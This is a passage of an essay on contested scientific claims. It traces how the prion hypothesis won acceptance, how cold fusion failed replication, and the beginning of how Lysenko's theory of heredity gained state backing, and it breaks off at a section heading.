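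Researchers offered many explanations, including small DNA viruses, fragments of cell membrane and self-copying sugars. In 1967 the theoretical chemist John Griffith wrote that the agent was "probably a protein without nucleic acid", as *Human prion diseases and the prion protein* recounts. He also suggested ways such a protein might multiply. It could switch on a gene the animal already had, so that the animal's cells made more of it, or it could have two shapes, with molecules in one shape converting those in the other. His proposal had little effect, and most researchers kept looking for a virus.

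### Prusiner's claim

Prusiner's interest began in 1972, when a patient of his died of CJD within two months. He decided to purify the scrapie agent and find out what it was made of. Progress was slow because measuring the infectivity of one sample took about 60 mice and a year. *Prions* (Prusiner, 1998), his Nobel lecture, describes switching to hamsters, which fell ill so quickly that he could get a result from four animals in 70 days. He could then test many purification methods at once.

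Prusiner's paper *Novel proteinaceous infectious particles cause scrapie* (1982) gave six lines of evidence that the scrapie agent contains a protein it needs to infect. For example, enzymes that digest protein made the agent less infectious. Five procedures that attack nucleic acids failed to inactivate it. He named the agent a prion, from "proteinaceous" and "infectious".

Prusiner's paper was more cautious than its reputation suggests. *An Orthodox Heresy* (Reeves, 2002), a study of how he promoted his theory, quotes the two models he offered. He called a small piece of nucleic acid inside a tight protein coat "most plausible" and a protein with no nucleic acid "clearly heretical". But he gave the agent a name that emphasised protein, and he spent the rest of the paper on what might follow if the heretical model were true. His original co-author, Frank Masiarz, withdrew because he saw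 no point in naming something that nobody yet knew to exist.

The best early reply came from Richard Kimberlin, another scrapie researcher. He proposed that the agent was a "virino", a nucleic acid too small to code for a protein, wrapped in host protein. This fitted Prusiner's data without requiring a new kind of infection. Kimberlin also had a precedent. In 1935 the chemist Wendell Stanley crystallised tobacco mosaic virus and took it for an infectious protein, but it turned out to contain RNA.

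Prusiner later admitted that his critics had a strong case. He compared them to the scientists who had refused to believe that genes consist of DNA, but pointed out that those scientists had little evidence for their alternative. The critics of prions had more than 30 years of evidence that organisms store their genetic information in nucleic acid.

Some critics objected more to the name than to the experiments. In 1985 Richard Carp and colleagues complained that Prusiner used "prion" both for a protein alone and for a protein with some nucleic acid inside. Under the wider definition, he could have claimed success whichever model was right. He therefore counts as vindicated only if the agent has no nucleic acid.

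### A well-funded heretic

The US National Institutes of Health gave Stanley Prusiner $56 million between 1975 and 1997, about $2.5 million a year, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Stanley Ben Prusiner*. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Stanley Prusiner* nevertheless presents him as a scientist with very little funding whose colleagues warned him against his subject. Before 1982, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did stop supporting him, and his university, the University of California, San Francisco, refused him tenure. But the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and the Sherman Fairchild Foundation helped to pay for his mice and hamsters, and the university reversed its decision.

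Prusiner was an insider who ran experiments throughout the dispute. According to the American Association of Immunologists, he responded to the controversy by searching hard for a nucleic acid that would have refuted his hypothesis, and he did not find one.

### How a shape can spread

A protein chain has to fold before it can function. The normal prion protein, PrP, sits on the surface of healthy cells. About 40% of it is coiled into helices, and very little of it forms the flat structure called a beta-sheet. The disease-causing form has the same sequence of amino acids, but about 45% of it is beta-sheet. When a misfolded copy meets a normal one, the normal copy refolds to match, and both can then convert others. If the number of misfolded copies doubled every week, a single copy would become about a million in twenty weeks.

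This explains several oddities. Radiation that damages genes does little because the agent has none. The immune system does not react because the protein is the body's own. The disease can also begin without infection if a mutation makes the protein more likely to misfold.

It also challenged the belief, accepted by biochemists for more than 25 years, that the order of a protein's amino acids determines a single working shape. PrP appeared to have two stable shapes. According to Outlook's *A Mystery Unfolds*, much of the resistance was to the idea that one misfolded protein could make another misfold, since nobody could explain in detail how this happened.

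### The experiments

Critics first asked where the protein's sequence came from if the agent carried no genes. In 1985 researchers, including the molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, found the gene for PrP in the infected animals' own DNA, and healthy animals had it too. Prusiner's group then searched purified prions for nucleic acid coding for PrP and found less than one molecule of it per 500 infectious doses, so the agent evidently did not carry the gene.

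Healthy and infected tissue contained similar amounts of the RNA used to make PrP. This at first looked bad for Prusiner, and some researchers concluded that the protein had nothing to do with infection. But healthy animals make PrP in its normal shape, which enzymes digest easily, while the form in sick animals partly resists them.

The PrP gene also explained why Libyan Jews in Israel developed CJD about 30 times as often as other Israelis. The patients carried a mutation in the gene, though some investigators had thought they caught the disease from lightly cooked sheep's brain. By 1998 geneticists knew of more than 20 mutations that cause inherited prion diseases. A virus could explain this only if it were present everywhere and harmed people with the mutations, whereas the prion theory predicts that a change in the protein could start the disease by itself.

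In the early 1990s Weissmann and his colleagues tested the theory more directly, using mice without the PrP gene. If prions multiply by converting normal PrP, they would have nothing to convert in these mice. The mice did not get sick when injected with infected material. Adriano Aguzzi, a neuropathologist working with Weissmann, told Science (2011) that this was the tipping point for him. When researchers restored the gene, the animals became susceptible again, according to *Evidence for Prion-Like Mechanisms in Several Neurodegenerative Diseases*.

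Defenders of the virus theory replied that PrP might be the receptor through which the virus enters a cell, in which case mice without PrP would also resist infection. This was a reasonable reply, so the experiment proved only that the disease needs PrP. The result still favoured Prusiner, because his theory had predicted it and the virus theory needed an extra assumption to explain it.

Evidence for prions also came from yeast. In 1994 the geneticist Reed Wickner proposed that two puzzling inherited traits in baker's yeast came from prion forms of the yeast's own proteins, Sup35p and Ure2p. Researchers later made Sup35p in bacteria, folded it into fibres and put the fibres into yeast cells, which acquired the trait linked to that protein. This answered the objection that proteins cannot pass on a shape at all, but it didn't show that scrapie works the same way.

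Critics wanted to see pure protein infect a mammal. In 2004, seven years after Prusiner received his Nobel Prize, his group reported that synthetic PrP had made mice ill. *Infection by Protein* (Journal of Young Investigators, 2017) quotes the study's lead author, Giuseppe Legname, calling it the first direct demonstration in mammals.

Other laboratories tried to rule out a virus by multiplying prions in test tubes without living cells, which viruses need to reproduce. Claudio Soto's method mixes a little infected brain tissue with normal PrP. The misfolded copies convert the normal ones, the researchers break up the clumps that form, and the cycle repeats. The product makes mice ill. Bruce Chesebro, a virologist who had been undecided for years, told Science that these results had moved him towards the prion theory.

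In 2010 Jiyan Ma and colleagues mixed laboratory-made PrP with fatty molecules that help it misfold and injected the mixture into the brains of normal mice, which developed prion disease. Many earlier experiments had used mice engineered to make extra PrP, because normal mice can take so long to fall ill that they die of old age first. Nobody had repeated Ma's result when Science covered the dispute in 2011, but other groups have since made infectious prions from protein grown in bacteria.

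The last major puzzle was how prions could have strains. Infected brain tissue from a single species can kill genetically identical mice after a few months or only after years, and in viruses such differences come from genes. Prusiner argued that each strain is a different misfolded shape. Since 2021 electron microscopists have mapped prion fibres from infected brains almost atom by atom. The fibres are stacks of flattened PrP molecules, and the end of a stack can act as a mould for the next molecule. The molecules do fold differently in different strains.

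### The remaining critics

Laura Manuelidis, a neuropathologist at Yale, has argued since the 1980s that viruses cause these diseases and that misfolded PrP is the body's reaction to them. In 2007 she reported finding small virus-like particles in infected tissue but not in uninfected samples. Chesebro sympathised but replied that this was only a correlation. Weissmann thought her laboratory work was sound but faulted her interpretation, saying she went through "contortions" to fit the data to a virus. Manuelidis made much the same criticism of the prion researchers.

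She and other doubters can point to some real difficulties. Misfolded PrP sometimes turns up in tissue that isn't infectious, and some infectious tissue has no detectable misfolded PrP. Prions also stick to laboratory equipment, so an apparently pure sample may be contaminated. David Asher of the US Food and Drug Administration complained that researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments and that papers supporting the prion theory are easier to publish. Maurizio Pocchiari, an Italian neurologist, rejected the idea of a conventional virus but noted that something else always remains with PrP after purification.

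None of this makes a virus likely. Manuelidis argues that it has escaped detection because it is so scarce, even in diseased brains. But however scarce the virus, an infectious dose should contain at least about one particle. Prusiner's lecture cites a test in which researchers added one particle of tobacco mosaic virus for each infectious dose of scrapie and could detect it. Purified prions contained no nucleic acid longer than about 50 units at that concentration. A hidden virus would have to be harder to detect than tobacco mosaic virus, need PrP to infect anything, and survive or arise in a test tube of purified protein. These assumptions are hard to believe together, even if each might be defensible alone.

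Manuelidis was an insider too, with tenure and a federal grant she had held for more than 30 years. The grant was worth $539,000 a year in 2011, far less than Prusiner's average. By then, Prusiner's supporters were treating a dissenter much as virologists had treated him. Manuelidis blamed his Nobel Prize for making funding harder to get, and said one prominent scientist had walked out when she began a talk.

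A few researchers still reject the standard account. *Prion protein PrP nucleic acid binding and mobilization implicates retroelements* proposes that retroelements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within the genome, are the part that replicates. *The Prion Hypothesis at Forty* criticizes the theory for separating the study of these diseases from the study of what PrP normally does. But *A conversation with Stanley Prusiner* calls the theory orthodoxy. It remains the standard view in 2026, and nobody has found a virus that causes these diseases. It is less settled whether natural prions need a helper molecule, such as a fat, and Prusiner himself said in 1998 that he could not exclude one.

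Reeves gives more credit to Prusiner's language. She shows that he and his colleagues used "prion" in titles and tables as though prions were known to exist, and that other scientists adopted the word before the evidence justified it. This may well explain why the theory spread so early, but it can't explain why mice without the PrP gene stayed healthy. Reeves does not claim to have shown that rhetoric caused the theory's success.

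### Whether prions broke the central dogma

Biologists who called the theory heretical often had in mind a principle that Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, proposed in 1958 and named the central dogma of molecular biology: once information has passed into protein, it cannot get out again. In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) listed three transfers that should never occur: protein to DNA, protein to RNA and protein to protein. He wrote that the discovery of a cell that could carry out even one of them would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology". In the same article, he mentioned the nature of the scrapie agent as an unsolved problem.

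Crick's central dogma, as he stated it in 1958, ruled out the transfer of information from one protein to another. Citizendium's *Central dogma of molecular genetics* shows that he defined information as the precise order of the units in a nucleic acid or a protein. Prions don't contradict this, because a prion passes on its shape, while the order of amino acids still comes from the host's gene. Bussard (2005), in *A scientific revolution?*, suggests that prions may challenge the dogma. Aunger concludes that it fell when biologists discovered prions, but leaves out Crick's definition of information, which comes right after the passage Aunger quotes.

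Prions do not copy their own sequence. As Prusiner explains, they have the sequence of the animal in which they last multiplied, so hamster prions growing in a mouse produce more protein with the mouse sequence. The biologist Matthew Cobb therefore concludes, in Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*, that prions leave the central dogma intact. Crick wrote in 2003 that he knew of no exceptions to it.

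*The prion challenge to the `central dogma' of molecular biology, 1965-1991* argues that many biologists used "central dogma" loosely for a group of related beliefs, including beliefs about infection, replication and protein folding. Prions contradicted some of these beliefs, and biologists had to give them up. Crick had adopted one of them in the 1950s, when he set the problem of folding aside and assumed that protein chains mostly fold themselves.

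The prion hypothesis arguably challenged a whole field, because it changed what biologists mean by infection and showed that organisms can inherit a trait through the shape of a protein. Researchers have also used it to study how misfolded proteins spread through the brain in Alzheimer's disease and other common disorders. It overturned almost everything that specialists in scrapie and CJD had believed about the cause of those diseases.

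The case against is stronger for biology as a whole. Viruses and bacteria still reproduce with nucleic acid, the genetic code is unchanged, and a microbiologist who had never heard of prions could still treat nearly every known infection correctly. Prusiner's theory added a rare exception to the rules of infection and a new way for proteins to behave, a much smaller change than Wegener's. Its scope puts it between the two rows of the table, probably nearer the single claims.

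This was harder to see in 1982, when nobody yet knew that the host supplied the gene. A protein that copied its own sequence was still possible, and it would have broken the central dogma. Prusiner's challenge became narrower as the evidence for it improved. By 1984 he was writing in *Scientific American* that prions did not necessarily violate the dogma and that the latest results favoured less heretical explanations.

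Kimberlin had objected that the theory went outside the framework of molecular biology, but anyone who gave it tiny odds for that reason overestimated how much it would overturn. There were other good reasons for doubt. Every infectious agent that biologists understood had nucleic acid, and they had once mistaken tobacco mosaic virus for pure protein. An outsider in 1982 who thought the protein-only model was probably wrong would have agreed with Prusiner's own paper. By the mid-1990s, after the work on the gene and the mice, the same outsider should have thought it was probably right.

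## Cold fusion, a challenge that failed replication

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a small glass cell. Fleischmann, of the University of Southampton, was one of the world's leading electrochemists, and Pons, of Utah, was his former student. They said the cell's heat output was four times the power they put in.

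Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. It heats the Sun, but it is hard to achieve on Earth because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another. Physicists usually have to heat the fuel to tens of millions of degrees. If a cell on a laboratory bench could produce fusion instead, the world would have a cheap and clean source of energy.

The university was in a hurry because Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was about to publish a similar but much weaker claim. The two teams had apparently agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. Instead, Utah held a press conference a day earlier, and Fleischmann and Pons published a short paper in a chemistry journal. The philosopher Huw Price (2022) mentions in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that Fleischmann had asked a family friend, a science journalist, about the press conference,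 and the friend had advised against it. Laboratories around the world began trying to replicate the experiment without having its details.

### The cell and the heat

The fuel was deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton. Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, describe an insulated flask of heavy water (water made with deuterium) and a lithium salt, with a palladium rod inside a coil of platinum wire. An electric current splits the heavy water, and deuterium soaks into the palladium, which can hold a lot of it. They calculated that compressing deuterium gas to the same degree would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres, and they wondered whether nuclei under such pressure might fuse. The nuclear chemist John Huizenga later said that they had misread the equation behind this figure. The true pressure was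 probably between 10,000 and 20,000 atmospheres.

Fleischmann and Pons ran the cells for days and compared the heat they produced with the electricity they used. The excess heat increased with the current and with the volume of palladium. At its highest, it exceeded 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours. That is a total of over 4 million joules per cubic centimetre, more than a hundred times the heat from burning the same volume of petrol. One palladium cube partly melted and vaporised, destroying the cell and part of the fume cupboard. Fleischmann and Pons thought it "inconceivable" that the heat came from anything but a nuclear process.

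### What the fusion should have emitted

Deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.3 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and releases about 4 MeV. The average energy per fusion is about 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

For a palladium rod 4 millimetres thick and 10 centimetres long, Fleischmann and Pons reported 1.75 watts of excess heat. A watt is one joule per second, so

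fusions per second = 1.75 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 3 × 10¹²

Half of these should emit a neutron, producing about 1.5 trillion neutrons a second. For a rod of the same size at the same current, the chemists reported about 40,000, which is nearly 40 million times too few. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, published that June, gives a factor of a billion because it starts from the highest heat output. An unshielded source of 1.5 trillion neutrons a second would give a person a metre away a fatal dose within hours.

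Fleischmann and Pons wrote that the heat would require between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ fusions a second, while their tritium measurements implied only 10,000 to 20,000. They concluded from this mismatch that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. Readers of the paper could therefore see that ordinary deuterium fusion did not explain the heat, even before another laboratory had run the experiment.

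Then the 40,000 neutrons became doubtful too. Part of the evidence for them was a peak in the gamma rays from the water around the cell, since hydrogen emits gamma rays of 2.22 MeV when it captures neutrons. Ronald Parker, Richard Petrasso and their colleagues at MIT measured the gamma rays that neutrons produce in water and found that the published peak had the wrong shape and intensity. The chemists issued a correction that reduced the scale on their graph from 25,000 counts to 1,000. In May they said they no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements, though they stood by their heat measurements.

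### Huizenga's three miracles

Huizenga, who co-chaired the US government's first review of cold fusion, said that it needed three miracles.

One was that the nuclei fused at all. Quantum mechanics allows two nuclei to "tunnel" through the barrier created by their repulsion, but the probability drops steeply as the distance between them grows. The nuclei in a deuterium molecule are 0.074 nanometres apart, and in 1986 Jones and a colleague calculated that they would fuse at a rate of about 10⁻⁷⁰ per second. Even a rate a million times higher would produce only about one fusion a year in a ball of cold deuterium as heavy as the Sun. To explain the Utah heat, each pair of nuclei had to fuse at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per second, which is 10⁶⁰ times the 1986 figure. Palladium should make the rate even lower, because it holds the nuclei farther apart than the molecule does.

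The missing neutrons also conflicted with known nuclear physics. Deuterium nuclei can fuse into helium-4 and emit a gamma ray, but only about once in a million fusions. To explain the missing neutrons, palladium would have to make this rare outcome almost the only one.

That would still not explain the missing gamma rays. Each fusion into helium-4 releases about 24 MeV, so 1.75 watts of heat should come with more than 400 billion powerful gamma rays a second, but nobody detected them. Chemists at Utah suggested that the metal absorbed the energy directly as heat. Physicists knew of no way for the energy to spread through the metal so quickly.

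One unknown process might account for all three miracles, but no one has found one, and accepting it would have forced physicists to rethink much of what they knew. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per atom and nuclear reactions involve millions, so physicists expect the metal around a nucleus to have almost no effect on it. They also use tunnelling to explain radioactive decay and how stars burn. If their tunnelling calculations were wrong by sixty powers of ten in palladium, they would have to explain why the same theory works so well elsewhere.

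Price thinks that cold fusion conflicted less with established physics. He argues that nobody doubts nuclei store the energy, and that a new way to release it would not break a fundamental law, as a particle travelling faster than light would. He reports that every physicist he has asked agrees. He is right that cold fusion is not strictly impossible. But physicists already knew how to make cold nuclei fuse by replacing the electron in the molecule with a muon, a particle about 200 times heavier that pulls the nuclei about 200 times closer together. They accepted this method because it followed from their theory of tunnelling, whereas Fleischmann and Pons needed an exception to that theory.

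### The attempts to repeat it

The first reports were encouraging. Two groups at Texas A&M University measured 10 to 25% more heat than the energy they put in. Robert Huggins at Stanford found excess heat with heavy water but not with ordinary water, as one would expect if deuterium were fusing. The Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons.

These results did not last. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector gave false readings when warm. Texas A&M found bad wiring in its thermometers. Huggins's excess heat was a temperature difference of about one degree, which chemical differences between heavy and ordinary water could explain.

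The chemist Nathan Lewis and his colleagues at Caltech tried many versions of the cell and found neither excess heat nor radiation. A team at MIT ran a pair of matched cells for ten days, measuring the heat and looking for neutrons, gamma rays, helium and tritium, and did not reproduce the effect. In the spring, Britain's nuclear research laboratory at Harwell called its early results disappointingly negative, and in November it published a full negative report in *Nature*. *Physics Today* also lists failed replications at IBM, Bell Labs, Oak Ridge, Chalk River in Canada and several universities.

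The most direct test used the chemists' own equipment. Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues measured radiation from cells in Pons's laboratory and found no sign of fusion (*Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons*, 1990). A lawyer for Pons and Fleischmann threatened to sue unless Salamon's team retracted the paper, and later apologised.

Jones made a separate claim, reporting a few neutrons and no excess heat. His fusion rate was about 100 trillion times too low to explain the heat Fleischmann and Pons reported. A team from Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory copied his setup as closely as it could and found that any fusion must be at least ten times rarer than he had said. Even if Jones had been right, his result would have been interesting physics but would not have supported Fleischmann and Pons's claim.

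### Where the heat may have come from

Nathan Lewis found that a badly placed thermometer or a lack of stirring could make a cell seem to produce extra heat. If the water near the thermometer is warmer than the rest, the experimenter will overestimate the heat in the whole cell. Walter Meyerhof of Stanford reached the same conclusion with a mathematical model of a cell.

Fleischmann and Pons presented their figures in a way that made the effect look larger. They compared the excess heat with the energy input in three ways, and only one gave values far above 100%. That calculation assumed a cell running at 0.5 volts, which Nathan Lewis thought was about six times too low. When they compared the excess heat with all the electrical energy they actually supplied, it was between 5% and 53%.

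Some of this may have been chemical. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and these gases carry energy away as they bubble off. Fleischmann and Pons allowed for that loss. But if some of the gas recombined inside the cell, it would give the energy back as heat and look like an excess. The most heat that recombination could add is

heat = 1.54 volts × current

For the 4-millimetre rod at the lowest current, about 0.1 amps, this gives 0.155 watts, and they reported an excess of 0.153 watts. By the same calculation, recombination could have supplied the whole excess in seven of the nine rod experiments in their table.

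Recombination could not have supplied all the excess heat in the other two experiments, which used the thickest rod at higher currents. For the rod in the neutron calculation, it could account for at most 1.2 of the reported 1.75 watts. The chemists also said they had to add as much heavy water as the cells would lose if all the gas escaped. Recombination therefore does not fully explain the results, and it is still unclear exactly what went wrong in each Utah experiment.

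In 1926, decades before the cold fusion claim, two chemists in Berlin, Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters, reported that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium. They withdrew the claim the next year, after realising that the helium had come from the air.

### The official reviews

A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989 that it had found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy. It advised against a special programme but supported modest funding for well-focused experiments. By then most physicists had stopped working on the question, and some were calling cold fusion pathological science.

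A second review in 2004 asked 18 reviewers to judge the research since then. They split about evenly on whether the cells had produced excess heat. Price notes that one reviewer was completely convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, and about a third were at least somewhat convinced. Most reviewers, including those who accepted that there was excess heat, complained that experimenters could not repeat the effect reliably and that it had not grown in more than a decade of work. The review's overall conclusions were much the same as in 1989, but nearly all the reviewers thought agencies should consider good individual proposals.

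The split shows that some informed people did not consider cold fusion absurd, but it is a poor result after 15 years. Over a similar period, Prusiner and other researchers found the gene for the prion protein and made mice that could not catch prion disease, but cold fusion researchers could not tell another laboratory how to produce the heat every time.

### Google, ARPA-E and the 2025 experiment

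In the mid-2010s Google reopened the question, spending about $10 million on research by groups at MIT, the University of British Columbia, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere. In 2019 the chemist Curtis Berlinguette and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They could not rule it out entirely, because they had been unable to create the conditions thought most likely to produce it. They had also built better instruments for measuring heat and learned more about metals packed with hydrogen.

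The European Union then gave nearly €10 million to two projects, according to Price. In 2021 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for speculative energy research, held a workshop on "low-energy nuclear reactions", the name most researchers in the field now prefer. The agency acknowledged that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand, and proposed to fund a search for one. In 2023 it announced $10 million for eight projects.

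Berlinguette's laboratory did publish a fusion result, in *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fired a beam of deuterium ions at palladium, and some of the ions fused with deuterium already in the metal. An electrochemical cell attached to the palladium pushed in more deuterium, which gave the beam more nuclei to hit and raised the fusion rate by 15% on average. The University of British Columbia quotes Berlinguette as saying that one volt had the same effect as 800 atmospheres of pressure.

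The new experiment does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, although it also uses palladium, heavy water and an electric current. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) explains that the fusion comes from bombarding the metal with high-energy ions, which physicists have long known can fuse. The 1989 experiment in Utah had no ion beam, and the current was supposed to cause fusion by itself. The new team also looked for neutrons, which were the evidence missing in 1989, rather than excess heat, as EEPower's *Amid skepticism cold fusion experiments heat up again* points out.

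The amounts of energy are not comparable either. Nature Asia reports that the device produces about a billionth of a watt of fusion power for every 15 watts it uses. That power comes from fewer than 2,000 fusions a second, while the heat from the Utah rod would have needed 3 trillion a second. Chen and colleagues showed that chemistry can slightly increase the rate of a nuclear reaction that is already happening, and other laboratories can check the result.

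Work on fusion in metals continued in 2026. In August, Berkeley Lab (2026) offered to license a method in which alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in a metal loaded with deuterium. A licensing notice is much weaker evidence than a published experiment. The method again relies on fast particles from outside the metal, and the laboratory says it produces neutrons of the usual energy.

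### The reputation trap

Price argues that scientists have treated cold fusion irrationally since 1989. In his account, the subject is in a "reputation trap", in which researchers who take it seriously risk their standing, so most competent people stay away. Those who do work on it already look disreputable, so nobody reads their results. Scientists then dismiss new positive experiments because they "know", from other experiments that failed decades ago, that cold fusion is pseudoscience. As an example, he describes how a journal rejected, without review, a paper in which two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism.

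Price also argues that testing a false idea wastes a little money, while ignoring a true one could deprive the world of a source of clean energy. He thinks even a 5% chance that cold fusion is real would justify serious attention. He co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, and he worries that a warning about such a risk could fall into the same trap. In 2017 the centre invited a cold fusion researcher to a workshop on scientific mavericks, along with researchers on AI risk and nanotechnology.

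The trap is real to some extent. A US Navy scientist who helped to organise new experiments in 2021 said that colleagues had regarded the subject as a career ender. But the trap cannot explain why the original experiment failed in other laboratories. In April 1989 cold fusion did not yet have a bad reputation, and a chemist who confirmed it could have expected fame and perhaps a Nobel Prize. Researchers at Caltech, MIT and Harwell looked for the effect with the necessary equipment and expertise.

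Governments and companies that supported cold fusion also funded research into it. The state of Utah put $4.5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991 without finding excess heat. A laboratory backed by Toyota hired Fleischmann and Pons and stopped the work in 1998 after spending £12 million. Japan's government spent $20 million on a programme that ended in 1997, when its director, who had once promoted cold fusion, said the researchers could not achieve what was first claimed.

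Price replies that a failure to replicate is always provisional. Many supporters think the heat appears only when the palladium holds about one deuterium atom per palladium atom, and most of the early teams that failed did not report this ratio. Google's researchers also found it hard to reach the conditions they wanted. The objection is partly fair, but Fleischmann and Pons never reported the ratio in their own cells. Unless supporters can specify conditions that reliably produce the heat, they can always say that a failed experiment did not meet the right conditions.

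Price's own forecasts have done badly. In 2015 he suspected that the field would soon be mainstream, partly because of Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. Price bet several critics that within three years either Rossi or a California company called Brillouin Energy would have fairly convincing evidence of excess heat. In spring 2019 he wrote that Brillouin probably had what it claimed, based on reports from an experienced independent tester. Later that year, three physicists judging the bet agreed that neither Rossi nor Brillouin had such evidence. In 2022 Price gave at least 80% credence to similar claims by a Japanese company, Clean Planet.

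Price's case for occasional tests is better than his case for believing in the effect. Suppose the chance that cold fusion is real is Gregory Lewis's figure of one in 100,000, and that a $10 million programme would certainly detect it if it were real. The programme would be worth its cost if success was worth a trillion dollars, which is not absurd for a cheap source of clean energy. But a programme could easily miss a real effect, and the same reasoning would justify funding many other unlikely inventions. Each careful test that fails also makes the next one less worthwhile, and cold fusion has already had more of these failures than most unlikely ideas get.

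## Lysenkoism, a challenge that won power and was wrong

Most physicists gave up on cold fusion within months because other laboratories could not reproduce it. Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity also failed in trials, but in August 1948 the Soviet state made it the official doctrine of biology and banned the genetics it contradicted.

### What geneticists believed and what Lysenko proposed instead

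By the 1930s geneticists had good evidence that organisms inherit traits through genes, which are material units on the chromosomes in each cell. They thought genes sometimes mutate, but that the environment does not steer mutations towards what the organism needs. The German biologist August Weismann had argued that the cells that make eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, so a blacksmith does not pass on to his children the muscles he builds at work. Breeders who wanted hardier wheat therefore had to find plants with useful genes, cross them and select among the offspring.

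Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. Nikolai Vavilov, their leading plant scientist, travelled to about 50 countries and built a unique collection of seeds for breeding.

Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, began by studying how temperature affects plants. Winter wheat normally needs a cold period before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn. In the late 1920s Lysenko chilled the seeds and sowed them in spring, and the plants flowered in time for harvest. This technique is called vernalization.

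This observation was sound but not new. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) names American, Russian and German researchers who had already studied cold treatment without finding that it raised yields. Vavilov still thought it could help breeders cross plants from different parts of the world, which flower at different times, by letting them control when the plants flowered. According to *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017), Vavilov praised Lysenko's work at an international congress in 1932.

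Lysenko wrongly claimed that vernalization also changed the plant's heredity, so that winter wheat could permanently become spring wheat. With the philosopher Isaak Prezent, he turned this into a general theory that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. They called it Michurinist biology, after a popular fruit breeder who had just died and whose main ideas were quite different.

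In his 1948 report, published in English as *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), Lysenko dismissed the idea of a special hereditary substance as mysticism. He accepted that chromosomes exist and play a part in sexual reproduction, but he thought every particle of a living body, including the sap, carries heredity.

He also denied that members of the same species compete with one another. In October 1948 Stalin ordered peasants to plant millions of trees to soften the climate of western Russia. The reference publisher EBSCO says the plan was to plant them in clusters, in the belief that some would adjust to their new surroundings and survive. Crowding trees of one species does little harm if they don't compete, but most biologists would have expected the seedlings to take light and water from each other.

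Lysenko challenged a whole field. If he was right, biologists had to give up the gene, undirected mutation and much of Darwin's account of natural selection.

### Questionnaires and six tomato plants

Lysenko claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15%. According to A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog, his only evidence was questionnaires filled in by farmers. The blog is a weak source, but if it is right, his method could not have established the claim. A farmer who sows only treated seed cannot know what untreated seed would have produced in the same field that year. Soviet farmers also had good reason to tell officials that their campaign was working.

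In 1935 the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov analysed a large set of yield records for Lysenko's seed treatment. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, a magazine article, reports that Konstantinov found a gain of about 4 kilograms per hectare, while Lysenko claimed 20 times as much. Soviet wheat fields typically yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s, so Konstantinov's gain is about half of one per cent. The treatment damaged so many seeds that farms had to sow twice as many, and the extra seed alone must have weighed far more than 4 kilograms per hectare. The treatment also took a lot of labour and made it easier for a fungus to infect the grain. Soyfer (2001) says that Lysenko began to falsify results when the method failed.

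Lysenko described another of his trials in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), his closing speech to the August meeting. He had grafted a tomato with ordinary jagged leaves and yellowish fruit onto a variety with potato-like leaves and long red fruit. Neither part changed that year. He then sowed seed from the fruit of the lower, rooted plant. Most of the seedlings resembled that plant, but six had jagged leaves, and several of those had yellow fruit. Since chromosomes can't cross a graft, he concluded that the sap had carried the heredity of one variety into the other.

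The botanist Petr Zhukovsky suspected that pollen from the jagged-leaved variety had fertilised some of the flowers. Lysenko replied that a cross between these varieties always produces jagged leaves and red fruit in the first generation, whereas his plants had yellow fruit. The answer was reasonable, but it relied on the kind of regularity that Mendel had discovered and Lysenko rejected.

But there is a simpler explanation. Seeds from the grafted shoot would produce plants with jagged leaves and yellow fruit, and Lysenko had collected those seeds too. A few of them in the wrong packet would account for the yellow-fruited plants, and stray pollen could account for the others.

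He did not tell the meeting how many seedlings he had grown, so nobody could tell whether six was a large share or a tiny one. He also did not describe a control, such as seed from ungrafted plants of the same variety, which would have shown whether odd seedlings also appeared without a graft. He then claimed that grafting a young plant always modifies its heredity, even if nobody can see a change in the offspring, which meant that no graft could count as evidence against him.

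Statistics could have settled some of this, but Lysenko despised them. He told the meeting that geneticists resorted to probability because they did not understand living things. The audience laughed when he mocked a statistician who had said he found the chromosome theory easy to follow.

### How he won

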